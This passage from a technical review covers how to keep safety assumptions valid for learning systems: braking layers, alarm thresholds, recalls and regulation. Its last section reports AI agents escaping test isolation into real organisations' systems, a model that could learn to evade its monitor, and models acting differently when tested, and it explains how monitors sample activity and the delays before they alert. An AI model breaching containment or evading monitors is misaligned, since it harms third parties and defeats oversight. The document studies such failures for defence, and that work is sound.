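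That computation is the main obstacle. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) calls full recomputation during operation infeasible for most realistic systems. The filter that Sahin and colleagues tested in 2026 takes the friction value as an input, so it can use a new estimate without recomputation. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) continues the work on building safe sets from data with Gaussian processes.

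Some frameworks keep several candidate models instead of one. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which a system discards models that contradict its observations and keeps a proof for those that remain. The proof holds only if an accurate model was among the candidates. If the warehouse layer had models only for dry and wet floors and the floor was oily, it could discard both.

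A layer that revises its own model should lower its estimate of the braking deceleration quickly and raise it slowly, because overestimating it is the dangerous error. One stop at 2 m/s² proves that braking can be that weak, and even a hundred stops at 4.5 m/s² are little evidence of how the vehicle will brake on the next wet patch.

### When to hand control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control permanently once it had taken over. Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the neural network. The layer can simulate the network for a number of steps and check that it would not trigger the fallback again, or it can wait until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. In their framework, this choice affects how often control switches back and forth, but not safety.

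After an assumption has failed, neither condition is enough. Both use the model, so if it still contains 4 m/s², they will allow the return as soon as the aisle ahead is clear. The team should lift a restriction only on evidence about the assumption itself, such as several full-brake stops at the dock after the floor has dried. It should write down the required evidence when it imposes the restriction, because people may later become impatient with the slow vehicles.

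### Tracing the affected claims

For a lasting response, the team starts with the register's list of claims that depend on the failed assumption. Suppose the team expects the dock floor to be wet often and wants a guarantee that covers this. It has to check how each possible correction affects the other claims, because a change that repairs one claim can break another.

If the team keeps the trigger at 2.3 m and lowers the speed to 2.3 m/s, the vehicle again stops before a stationary pallet with the full margin, but it takes 1.45 s to stop instead of 1.05 s. If the team has also claimed that the vehicle stops before it meets a person walking towards it at 1.8 m/s, the layer must react to that person at 4.6 m instead of 3.9 m. To keep the 3.9 m distance, the team would have to lower the speed limit to just under 2 m/s.

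If the team keeps the speed at 3 m/s and moves the trigger to 3.4 m, every obstacle has to come into view at least 3.4 m ahead, so someone must check every shelf end again. The laser-based detector described earlier is certain to find anything at least 16.5 cm high at 2.3 m, but at 3.4 m it is certain to find only objects at least 22 cm high, so the longer trigger distance solves the problem for tall pallets but weakens the detection claim for low parcels.

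Some claims still hold when an assumption fails. For example, heavy loads travel at no more than 1.5 m/s, and when braking at 2 m/s² they need only 1 m to stop. A few test stops on a wet floor with a full load would confirm that figure.

Next, the team corrects the register entry. It can lower the value to 2 m/s² for the whole site or write separate entries for wet and dry floors. With separate entries, the 400 commissioning stops remain good evidence for the dry floor, but the wet-floor entry needs new tests. If the team took 2 m/s² from the lowest deceleration in the log, it cannot use the same log to confirm that value. With 299 new stops on the wet floor, all at 2 m/s² or more, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 wet-floor stops fall below 2 m/s².

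Then the team recomputes the speed and distance limits, tests the whole vehicle with them and releases the change. Zhou and colleagues separate accepting an update from releasing it. The team accepts a new version as the starting point for further work, and releases it to operate under stated conditions. One vehicle could therefore drive with the new limits in a closed aisle before the other 19 receive them.

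### Dynamic safety cases

An ordinary safety case describes the system at release, whereas engineers keep a dynamic safety case up to date throughout the system's life. They link every claim to the assumptions, measurements and software versions behind it, and when one of these changes, they mark the claim as open. An open claim might still be true, but nobody may rely on it until someone rechecks it. The vehicle needs an operating limit while an important claim is open.

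Zhou and colleagues describe a robot system called KnowBody. When it revises an estimate of its body, it suspends the rules that depend on that estimate until it has validated them again.

Zhou and colleagues list the checks that different kinds of change call for in a learning robot. A similar list for the warehouse vehicle could look like this:

| Change | Claims to reopen | Evidence that usually remains valid |
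|---|---|---|
| New tyres or floor coating | deceleration, braking distance, speed limit | reaction time, minimum obstacle height |
| New laser scanner | minimum obstacle height, lost readings, reaction time | brake tests |
| New fallback manoeuvre | safe set, trigger distance, safety of the handover | tests of the network alone |
| Retrained network | demand rate, share of dangerous situations that the layer resolves, distance at which obstacles come into view, alarm thresholds based on the network's signals | brake tests, minimum obstacle height |
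| Move to another site | claims about the floor, lighting, goods and people | checks of the layer's code |

Retraining needs particular care because the vehicle looks the same afterwards. A better score on the transport task does not show that the vehicle is still safe. Zhou and colleagues cite simulated tests in which methods that helped a controller retain its earlier tasks did not reliably preserve its safety. They recommend testing under both old and new conditions.

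The training data can also make a network depend on its safety layer. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum and compared two ways of handling unsafe commands. One method replaced each unsafe command with the fallback's safe command and trained the controller on the replacement. The other trained the controller on its own unsafe command with a large penalty. After a million training steps, they ran each controller from 1,000 starting positions without the safety layer. The controllers trained on replacements proposed an unsafe command in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. The result held for two learning algorithms, though only on this one small task.

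A warehouse team that retrains its network on driving logs could make the same mistake if the logs contain only the commands that reached the motors. Zhou and colleagues ask for logs that record proposed and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections by the safety layer can hide an unsafe controller.

Every release also adds risk, and the limits for successive releases add up, as they do for successive decisions. Twelve monthly releases, each with a limit of 1 in 1,000, could bring the total risk to 1.2% a year. Each limit has to come from evidence about the version it covers, so a figure for January's network cannot be used for June's.

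Zhou and colleagues suggest selective reassessment after a change: engineers identify the assumptions that the change has invalidated, reuse the evidence that is still valid and concentrate new trials on the open claims. They present this as a direction for research. Repeating every test after every change would be the most cautious policy, but on a physical machine it is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Thousands of extra full-brake stops, for example, would wear out the tyres being tested. The weak point of selective reassessment is the record of which claims depend on which assumptions. If nobody has recorded that the guarantee depends on how the network takes corners, retraining will not prompt engineers to recheck it. Occasional complete retests would help to find dependencies missing from the record.

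### Moving the alarm threshold

An easier response is to change the alarm so that it stops. The plant at Bhopal did this when it switched off its refrigeration and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. According to Leveson, the operating manual required the refrigeration unit to run, but the plant was losing money, and its owner had ordered savings without considering how they might affect safety. At the old threshold, the warmer tank would presumably have kept setting off the alarm, and correctly, because the tank was no longer refrigerated as the manual required.

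The plant had other warnings. An audit two years before the disaster found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, including alarms and the gas scrubber, but nobody corrected the problems. A similar accident killed one person the following year. Detection was therefore only part of the failure, and Leveson argues that a management process must ensure that people act on warnings.

In the warehouse, the same mistake could look like routine maintenance. Suppose the alarm that goes off when a stop's deceleration is below 4 m/s² is triggered every rainy day, and someone lowers the threshold to 3 m/s². At that deceleration, the vehicle needs 2.4 m to stop, but the layer still brakes at 2.3 m. The alarm now does not go off until the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

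Lowering the alarm threshold to 3 m/s² could also be legitimate if the team did it last, after adopting 3 m/s² as the design value, moving the braking point to 2.7 m, checking the other claims and testing the vehicle. The alarm would then again warn of a deceleration lower than the design allows. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the design value and braking point changed before the alarm threshold did.

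This is harder with learning robots because some thresholds have to change. After an update, the robot may visit different situations, and the network's internal signals that a monitor reads may change meaning. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for recalibration with evidence from the updated system, and they warn that raising thresholds merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. Suppose a monitor's alarms rise from 1% to 5% of frames after retraining. The new network may simply produce larger signals, or it may make more mistakes. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate would suppress the extra alarms in either case. Before changing the threshold, the team should examine a sample of the new alarms and count how many real errors the monitor would miss at the new setting.

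### A recall over freeway construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) traces Waymo's second recall of 2026 from the first restriction to a software fix. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, six times in all. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it identified and responded to freeway closures.

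On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

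The filing does not name a failed assumption, but the events suggest two. The cars' freeway driving relied on the software to recognise closures and to rank hazards correctly, so that a car would not drive into a work site to avoid a lesser danger. The measures taken after Phoenix concerned closures, and they could not prevent a car from entering a work zone to avoid something else. The April restriction ended with a specific set of improvements, and the May restriction required an explanation of the cause.

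Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and let remote staff help more when a car enters one. The filing includes no test results, so readers cannot judge how well the remedy works.

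The wait was longer in the Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that freeway rides there would resume within days.

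## What do standards and regulators require?

US law required Waymo to report the defects behind its recalls, but not to name the assumptions that had failed. How much a company must record about its safety assumptions, and how often it must check them, depends on the sector and on whether the duty comes from a regulation or a standard. Unlike regulations, standards are voluntary, although they can gain legal weight when a law, a contract or a regulator refers to them.

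### Which documents are binding?

Engineers of road vehicles have three main voluntary documents. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though no part is broken, such as the warehouse network mistaking silver film for open floor. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a provisional document, which ISO must convert or withdraw within six years.

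The UN rules on automated driving are meant to bind manufacturers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026. The rules consist of two texts because the countries involved belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185, which falls under a 1958 treaty, governs vehicle approval and was still a draft in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had given late July 2026 as the expected date.

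The companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 treaty that the US has joined. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country is expected to start adopting such a text into its own law, or to explain in writing why it cannot. The US is updating its own guidance, which will stay voluntary. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for the approval of fully automated vehicles.

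In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its non-binding guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed formal specifications in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which Torens and colleagues still described as future work in 2025. They explain that the established aviation software standard does not account for how a learned component depends on its data, but they also cite the view that existing rules are sufficient for most low-risk uses.

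IEC 61511 (2016, amended in 2017), a standard for process plants, is voluntary, but many regulators accept it as good practice. Nuclear operators in the EU must by law reassess their plants' safety at least every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes how to do this in SSG-25, a non-binding guide.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Envelope | Assumptions | Field data | Re-validation |
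|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | voluntary | intended function and ODD | known limits, foreseeable misuse | monitoring process planned before release | when monitoring reveals a new hazard |
| UL 4600 | voluntary | ODD and what happens outside it | part of the safety case | safety performance indicators | after a change, or when an indicator crosses its threshold |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary, provisional | inputs the AI component must handle | part of the safety argument | monitoring in operation | after a change to the AI component |
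| UN Regulation 185 | draft, binding once in force | ODD | part of the safety case | reports of serious occurrences | after software changes and in response to occurrences |
| EASA guidance | not binding | separate domains for the system and its learned component | design assumptions with thresholds | data for continuous safety assessment | over periods the applicant defines |
| IEC 61511 | voluntary, widely accepted by regulators | operating modes and environmental limits | demand rates and failure rates | demands, failures and test results | periodically, and after modifications |
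| Nuclear periodic safety review | binding in the EU | design basis and operating limits | safety analysis | experience from this plant and others | at least every ten years |

### Reviews by date and reviews by event

The older industries review their assumptions regularly. IEC 61511 requires plants to assess periodically whether staff operate and maintain the safety systems as the designers assumed. It sets no interval, but a binding US Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to update and revalidate the hazard analysis behind these systems at least every five years.

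A nuclear periodic safety review is broader. The IAEA's guide lists 14 topics, including ageing, external hazards, human factors and lessons from other plants. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as its original design. A similar review of the warehouse vehicle would check whether the brakes still deliver 4 m/s². It would also check whether one slow stop in 10,000 is still acceptable, which reviewers cannot determine by measuring the brakes.

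An outdated assumption contributed to the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The operator, TEPCO, designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 m and raised the figure to 5.7 m in 2002. A trial calculation in 2008 gave up to 15.7 m, but TEPCO had not built protection against such a wave by March 2011, when the tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 14 to 15 m. In its 2015 report, the IAEA found that Japan's rules on periodic reviews and on re-evaluating hazards were not fully in line with international practice. Reviewing the assumption every ten years might not have been enough, because TEPCO already had the new estimate and also needed a deadline for acting on it.

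The US does not require periodic safety reviews of this kind. Its nuclear regulator relies on continuous inspection, rules for assessing each change to a plant, and a separate review when an operator applies to extend a licence.

In the documents for learned systems, re-validation mostly depends on events. ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to set up a monitoring process before release, to find hazards that testing missed and respond to changes in traffic. UL 4600 ties measurements to claims in the safety case, as described earlier. Neither sets a date by which every assumption must be rechecked. A manufacturer could follow either one without retesting an assumption that has triggered no alarm, even if the log contains no evidence about whether it holds.

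EASA's guidance comes closest to the assumption register. EASA asks applicants to define target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether design assumptions still hold in service. It also defines the envelope more strictly than a list of ranges would. Torens and colleagues quote its definition of an ODD, which includes the distribution of each parameter and allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. Such a definition can exclude untested combinations of values that separate ranges would allow.

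Regulators also become involved at different times. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, the Federal Aviation Administration generally joins early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often joins near the end. An aviation regulator can therefore question an assumption before engineers have built the design around it.

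### What the UN rules leave open

The UN rules rely more on a company's processes and arguments than on tests with fixed pass marks, as Japan's representative explained to the forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after release. This approach can cover new technology without a new test for each design, but it requires auditors who can recognise a weak argument.

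Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, adds that the rules assume vehicles do not learn while driving. Manufacturers can still retrain the software outside the vehicle and then install it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum's working group on AI treats a retrained system as a new version, which needs re-validation, re-assessment and a controlled software update.

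Manufacturers have to report "critical and significant occurrences" once a system is in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to analyse every occurrence, though not every analysis would have to lead to a correction. The reports may omit minor events that reveal a false assumption, such as a slow stop that ends just short of a pallet, so the company needs its own record of them.

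Better early indicators could help. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on recorded road trips that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The recordings came from human drivers, so thresholds based on them may not suit an automated system that keeps different distances.

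The working group has also left several questions for a second phase. GlobalAutoRegs lists a common vocabulary for describing the ODD as missing from the first texts. Although description formats already exist, without a common vocabulary two manufacturers can describe the same ODD in ways that an authority cannot easily compare. Other open items include practical in-service monitoring, how large a software update should trigger a new assessment, and systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Japan warned that such a model makes it hard to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident.

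In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. The forum expects to adopt its guidance document in March 2027, and the working group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. A company that retrains its network every month would release 27 versions between October 2026 and that deadline.

### The EU AI Act

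The EU AI Act creates similar duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The provider must supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its performance or create a danger. These instructions in effect record the system's operating envelope and some of its assumptions. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and monitor its operation. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life under a written post-market monitoring plan, and must report serious incidents.

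These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in gas or water supply, and the 2028 date to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to those sectors' own laws.

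Under the Act, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. TRENDS Group, a think tank, objects that the meaning is unclear and that providers decide for themselves. The provider does usually have to make the first judgement on whether a change affects compliance, and it can overlook a dependency that its register does not list.

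### Are the duties met?

There is little public evidence. TRENDS Group cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. The survey concerned organisations in general, so it is a poor guide to companies that operate aircraft or chemical plants.

The National Academies committee concluded that governments had made progress with guidance, but that guidance alone could not meet the needs of safety-critical systems. Its report describes knowledge and practice at the end of 2024, before the UN vote, and examines methods and rules more than companies' compliance with them.

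The National Academies' strongest argument for duties after release concerns novelty detectors, which are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers test them on unfamiliar examples they have collected and assume that these represent whatever the system will encounter later. Nobody can check this assumption before deployment. For example, a detector that gets excellent results in tests with red, blue and striped pallets might still miss the silver ones a warehouse later receives. The committee therefore wants an "outer loop" in which engineers detect new conditions, collect data on them and retrain the system.

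In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, committee chair George Pappas said that machine learning researchers may be satisfied with 95% or 97% reliability, whereas safety engineers want error rates of 10⁻⁹. The first range means 3 to 5 errors in 100, which is 30 to 50 million times the rate safety engineers want. Field data cannot confirm the lower rate directly, because doing so at 95% confidence requires about 3 billion independent trials without an error. A warehouse fleet that makes 100 full-brake stops a day would need some 82,000 years to complete that many. A safety case for such a rate therefore has to combine evidence from several parts of the system and include assumptions about their independence.

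Enforcement has exposed a weakness in reporting duties. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over was a fallback manoeuvre that was safe only if nobody was under the car. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, as US rules required, but its first reports left out the dragging, which showed that this assumption had failed. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to meet additional reporting requirements.

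The National Academies committee wants an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses, publish regular results, and work with processes that force companies to upgrade deployed systems. It also thinks regulators should shift from investigating safety after accidents to requiring manufacturers to demonstrate it before wide use. These proposals would make regulators less dependent on companies' accounts, although the raw data would still come from the companies' vehicles.

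### Can a fixed cycle keep up with monthly software?

The case for periodic review is that event triggers, like the signposts described earlier, miss changes that nobody foresaw or noticed. An assumption that nobody recorded has no trigger. A scheduled review makes people check the assumptions even when no indicator shows a change. It also gives outsiders a date on which to ask for evidence.

The objection is that software changes much faster than any of these review cycles. With monthly retraining, a five-year review would examine one version in 60, and a ten-year review one in 120. That version might no longer be in use by the time the reviewers finished.

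Triggers based on the size of each change do not fully solve the problem, because small changes add up. Suppose every monthly release makes the warehouse layer's computer 10 ms slower, and the team re-validates the reaction time only when a release adds more than 20 ms, so no release triggers a check. After nine releases the reaction time is 0.39 s, which the margin just covers on a dry floor. After the tenth it is 0.4 s, and the vehicle needs 2.325 m to stop but brakes at 2.3 m. A yearly review would come two months too late.

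The team can fix the trigger by comparing each release with the last validated version instead of the previous release. The third release is then 30 ms slower than the validated version and triggers a check. The same principle could help the UN working group set thresholds for software updates.

Some regulators avoid repeated approvals by examining the process for making changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers seek advance approval for a described set of changes and the tests each change must pass. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for vehicles that would cover data, validation, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid a new approval for each model update. The system would keep up with monthly releases, but a sound process can still produce a faulty version, so someone has to test each version.

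Frequent releases also limit the field evidence for each version. Brake data remain useful after retraining, but a team that retrains monthly collects at most a month of field data on how the current network approaches obstacles, so it has to rely more on tests before release or retrain less often.

The National Academies committee recommends building monitors into the system and having auditors re-evaluate it periodically. For the warehouse, this could mean testing every new network before release, checking the braking log monthly, and auditing the whole register yearly. The auditor would repeat some full-brake tests, look for unrecorded assumptions, and compare the current vehicle with the one the team originally validated.

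## Do these methods carry over to safety layers around language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Developers put safety layers around these agents too, and the layers' guarantees depend on assumptions about the conditions of use.

Suppose the warehouse company uses an agent to read suppliers' emails and reorder stock. Classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, check incoming emails and outgoing messages. Limits on tools and network access cap each order at €5,000 and keep the agent off the internet. An action monitor follows the agent's work and can block an action or pause the run. The company could add these layers to its assumption register.

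| Layer | Assumptions | Measurable sign | Review events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | emails are in English or German and at most 2,000 words long, as in the tests; every email passes through the classifier | share of emails by language and length; emails received compared with emails checked | a supplier from another country; a new classifier or language model |
| Tool and network limits | the agent has only the approved tools and can reach only the ordering system | the current tool list; an attempted outside connection before each run | a new tool, a network change, a new contractor |
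| Action monitor | runs last at most an hour; the agent's written reasoning matches what it does; alerts arrive in time to prevent harm | run length; time from action to alert; misses found in a second review | longer tasks, a more capable model |

Any of these assumptions can fail while the layer works perfectly. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but that those classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. Comparing the number of chats with the number of classifier results would have revealed the gap, but testing the classifiers' accuracy could not have.

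The envelope should include run length because models can retain instructions less well on long runs. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this as one cause of the failures OpenAI found when its staff tried a model built for long tasks. Tests before deployment had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole run, then restored limited access. A monitor that judges each action separately would also be vulnerable to the repeated proposals described earlier.

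### An isolation that nobody checked

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to three real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. An outside partner had built the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected without either knowing. The models also ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions, because the tests measure what a model can do without them. Anthropic notes that this is safe only if the environment contains the model. Nobody had validated the environment's isolation before the tests.

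On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic began its review and stopped all cyber evaluations. It searched 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six that had affected real organisations. In a later analysis, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed because it left out some runs that also had internet access. The first search had therefore relied on an assumption about which runs could have reached the internet. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

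In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that the earliest incident disclosed by then had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident extends the delay to about seven months.

Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to find rare events. If six runs are bad, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has only a 47% chance. Checking the connection works much better, because the assumption was false whenever the connection was open, even in runs where the model never used it. Supporting the braking claim takes about 30,000 clean stops, but a single successful connection to an outside address disproves isolation. A failed attempt to connect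 proves less, because it covers only one machine at one moment and the routes tried, so the team has to repeat the test before every evaluation.

Anthropic has since concluded that the models' own behaviour was also at fault, though it still believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices, and adopted them itself:

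- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before each one.
- Test the environment for weaknesses under close human supervision, and confirm that the model can solve the task within the permitted scope.
- State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks the model may use.
- Monitor each run live, end it if the model leaves that scope, and alert a person.

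Anthropic also wants prompts to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording is an assumption about the environment. If someone leaves a connection open, that assumption becomes false, but the instruction still applies.

OpenAI's July incident involved a different assumption, that the test environment's isolation was strong enough for the models inside it. The environment was cut off from the internet, so a connection check before the run would have found nothing wrong, but the isolation was too weak for those models. The isolation needed depends on what the model can do, so introducing a more capable model should trigger a review even if the network hasn't changed.

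OpenAI now applies this kind of trigger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It then extended its monitoring rule to all use of Astra with tools, and kept many Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that teams of its strongest models continuously test whether the containment holds.

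### No formula for the margin

The formula that sets the warehouse vehicle's 27 cm margin also gives the weakest braking that the margin can cover. A classifier has no such formula, so if it was tested on emails of up to 2,000 words, the team can't tell from its design whether it still works at 2,500 or 20,000. The team can see how far an email's score lies from the blocking threshold, but a large distance only means that the classifier is confident, and it can still be wrong.

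The team can partly make up for this by testing beyond the permitted range, for example by testing emails of up to 4,000 words but accepting only those up to 2,000. This gives a margin only for length. The content of an email has no scale comparable to metres per second, so two emails of the same length in the same language can contain completely different requests. Most surprises will therefore be novelties, cases that fall inside the written envelope only because the envelope omits the parameter that matters.

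Performance can also change when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of fraudulent emails in English and German but only 80% of those in Polish. If 2% of fraudulent emails are in Polish, it misses 1.4% of the total. If the company starts buying from Poland and that share rises to 30%, the same classifier misses 6.7%, almost five times as many. Developers appear to have published little about how their input classifiers perform as usage shifts, so outsiders cannot tell how large this effect is.

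The hardest difference is that people adapt. A wet floor does not react to the braking layer, but a fraudster whose emails never get through will write different ones. Suppose 3,000 fraudulent emails arrive and the classifier catches them all. The calculation used for the braking log would put the classifier's miss rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That limit applies to future emails only if fraudsters keep writing the same way, and the classifier's success gives them a reason to change. When somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it, so misses tend to arrive in groups, like slow stops on the same wet patch.

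Models can adapt during training as well. Anthropic built a classifier to monitor its higher-risk training environments and had to modify it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently, just as a brake test would be if the warehouse floor were dry only during the test. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking whether models do this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

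### Measuring misses and delays

An accelerometer records a slow stop even if nothing goes wrong, but an email that the classifier wrongly passes looks like any other email in the log. The team therefore has to search for misses.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI's monitoring starts with a quick screen of the model's internal signals, then sends a random 5% of the activity that passes to further review. If a million actions pass in a week, reviewers check 50,000 of them. If they find two real problems, the screen probably missed about 40. If they find none, it could still have missed up to about 60, at 95% confidence. Both figures double if the reviewers recognise only half of the problems they see. Because the sample comes from current activity, it reflects changes in people's behaviour. The sampling does not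 cover frontier training runs or OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, which skip the quick screen and go straight to an AI reviewer.

Reviewers also depend on assumptions. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reliably reflects what the agent is doing. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its three July incidents, the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but an offline monitor that relied on the reasoning missed one incident.

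The monitor's delay corresponds to the braking layer's 0.3 s reaction time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Nobody can calculate how quickly an agent might cause harm, so there is no formula for checking whether an hour is fast enough.

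Past incidents give a rough idea of how long detection takes. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes a simulation of the July incident in which the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment. In the real incident, they breached the outside company's systems more than 30 hours after that point. In a real September incident, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The simulation is weaker evidence because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Anthropic's live classifier avoids the delay by blocking a suspicious action before it runs, but each false alarm ends a task.

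### What developers write down

Developers' documents now contain several parts of a register. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which works as a periodic review. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report gives 20 August as the cutoff for most of its evidence, and a later report has a subsection on changes to Anthropic's safeguards since the previous report. Anthropic has also revised its conclusions. According to The Next Web, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low in February 2026 and low in August.

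OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives the clearest conditions for revisiting an argument. On 28 September 2026, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague who didn't help draft the argument looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. Pausing every affected run is cruder than reopening one claim at a time, as an ordinary register entry or a dynamic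 safety case does, but it also works when nobody has recorded which claims depend on the flaw.

Anthropic has done a review on that scale. Around April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and required every repaired one to pass certification again. It also learned that human reviewers had dismissed some correct alarms as false, which kept flawed environments in training. Zheng and colleagues recommend a more gradual approach for machines that use large models. They would give each written contract a version and update it along with the model, its training data and the evidence from use. They would also let a language model suggest missing assumptions, as long as someone checks the suggestions independently.

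### Are these safety cases?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the term "safety case" to frontier AI in its usual engineering sense.

OpenAI's procedure has much of the structure of a safety case, including a written argument, an independent critic, people with the authority to stop the work and a plan for what to do if the argument fails. The Ariane reviewers had no duty comparable to the critic's to look for flaws. Engineering safety cases also contain judgements that nobody can express as a failure rate, so a lack of numbers does not by itself disqualify a document.

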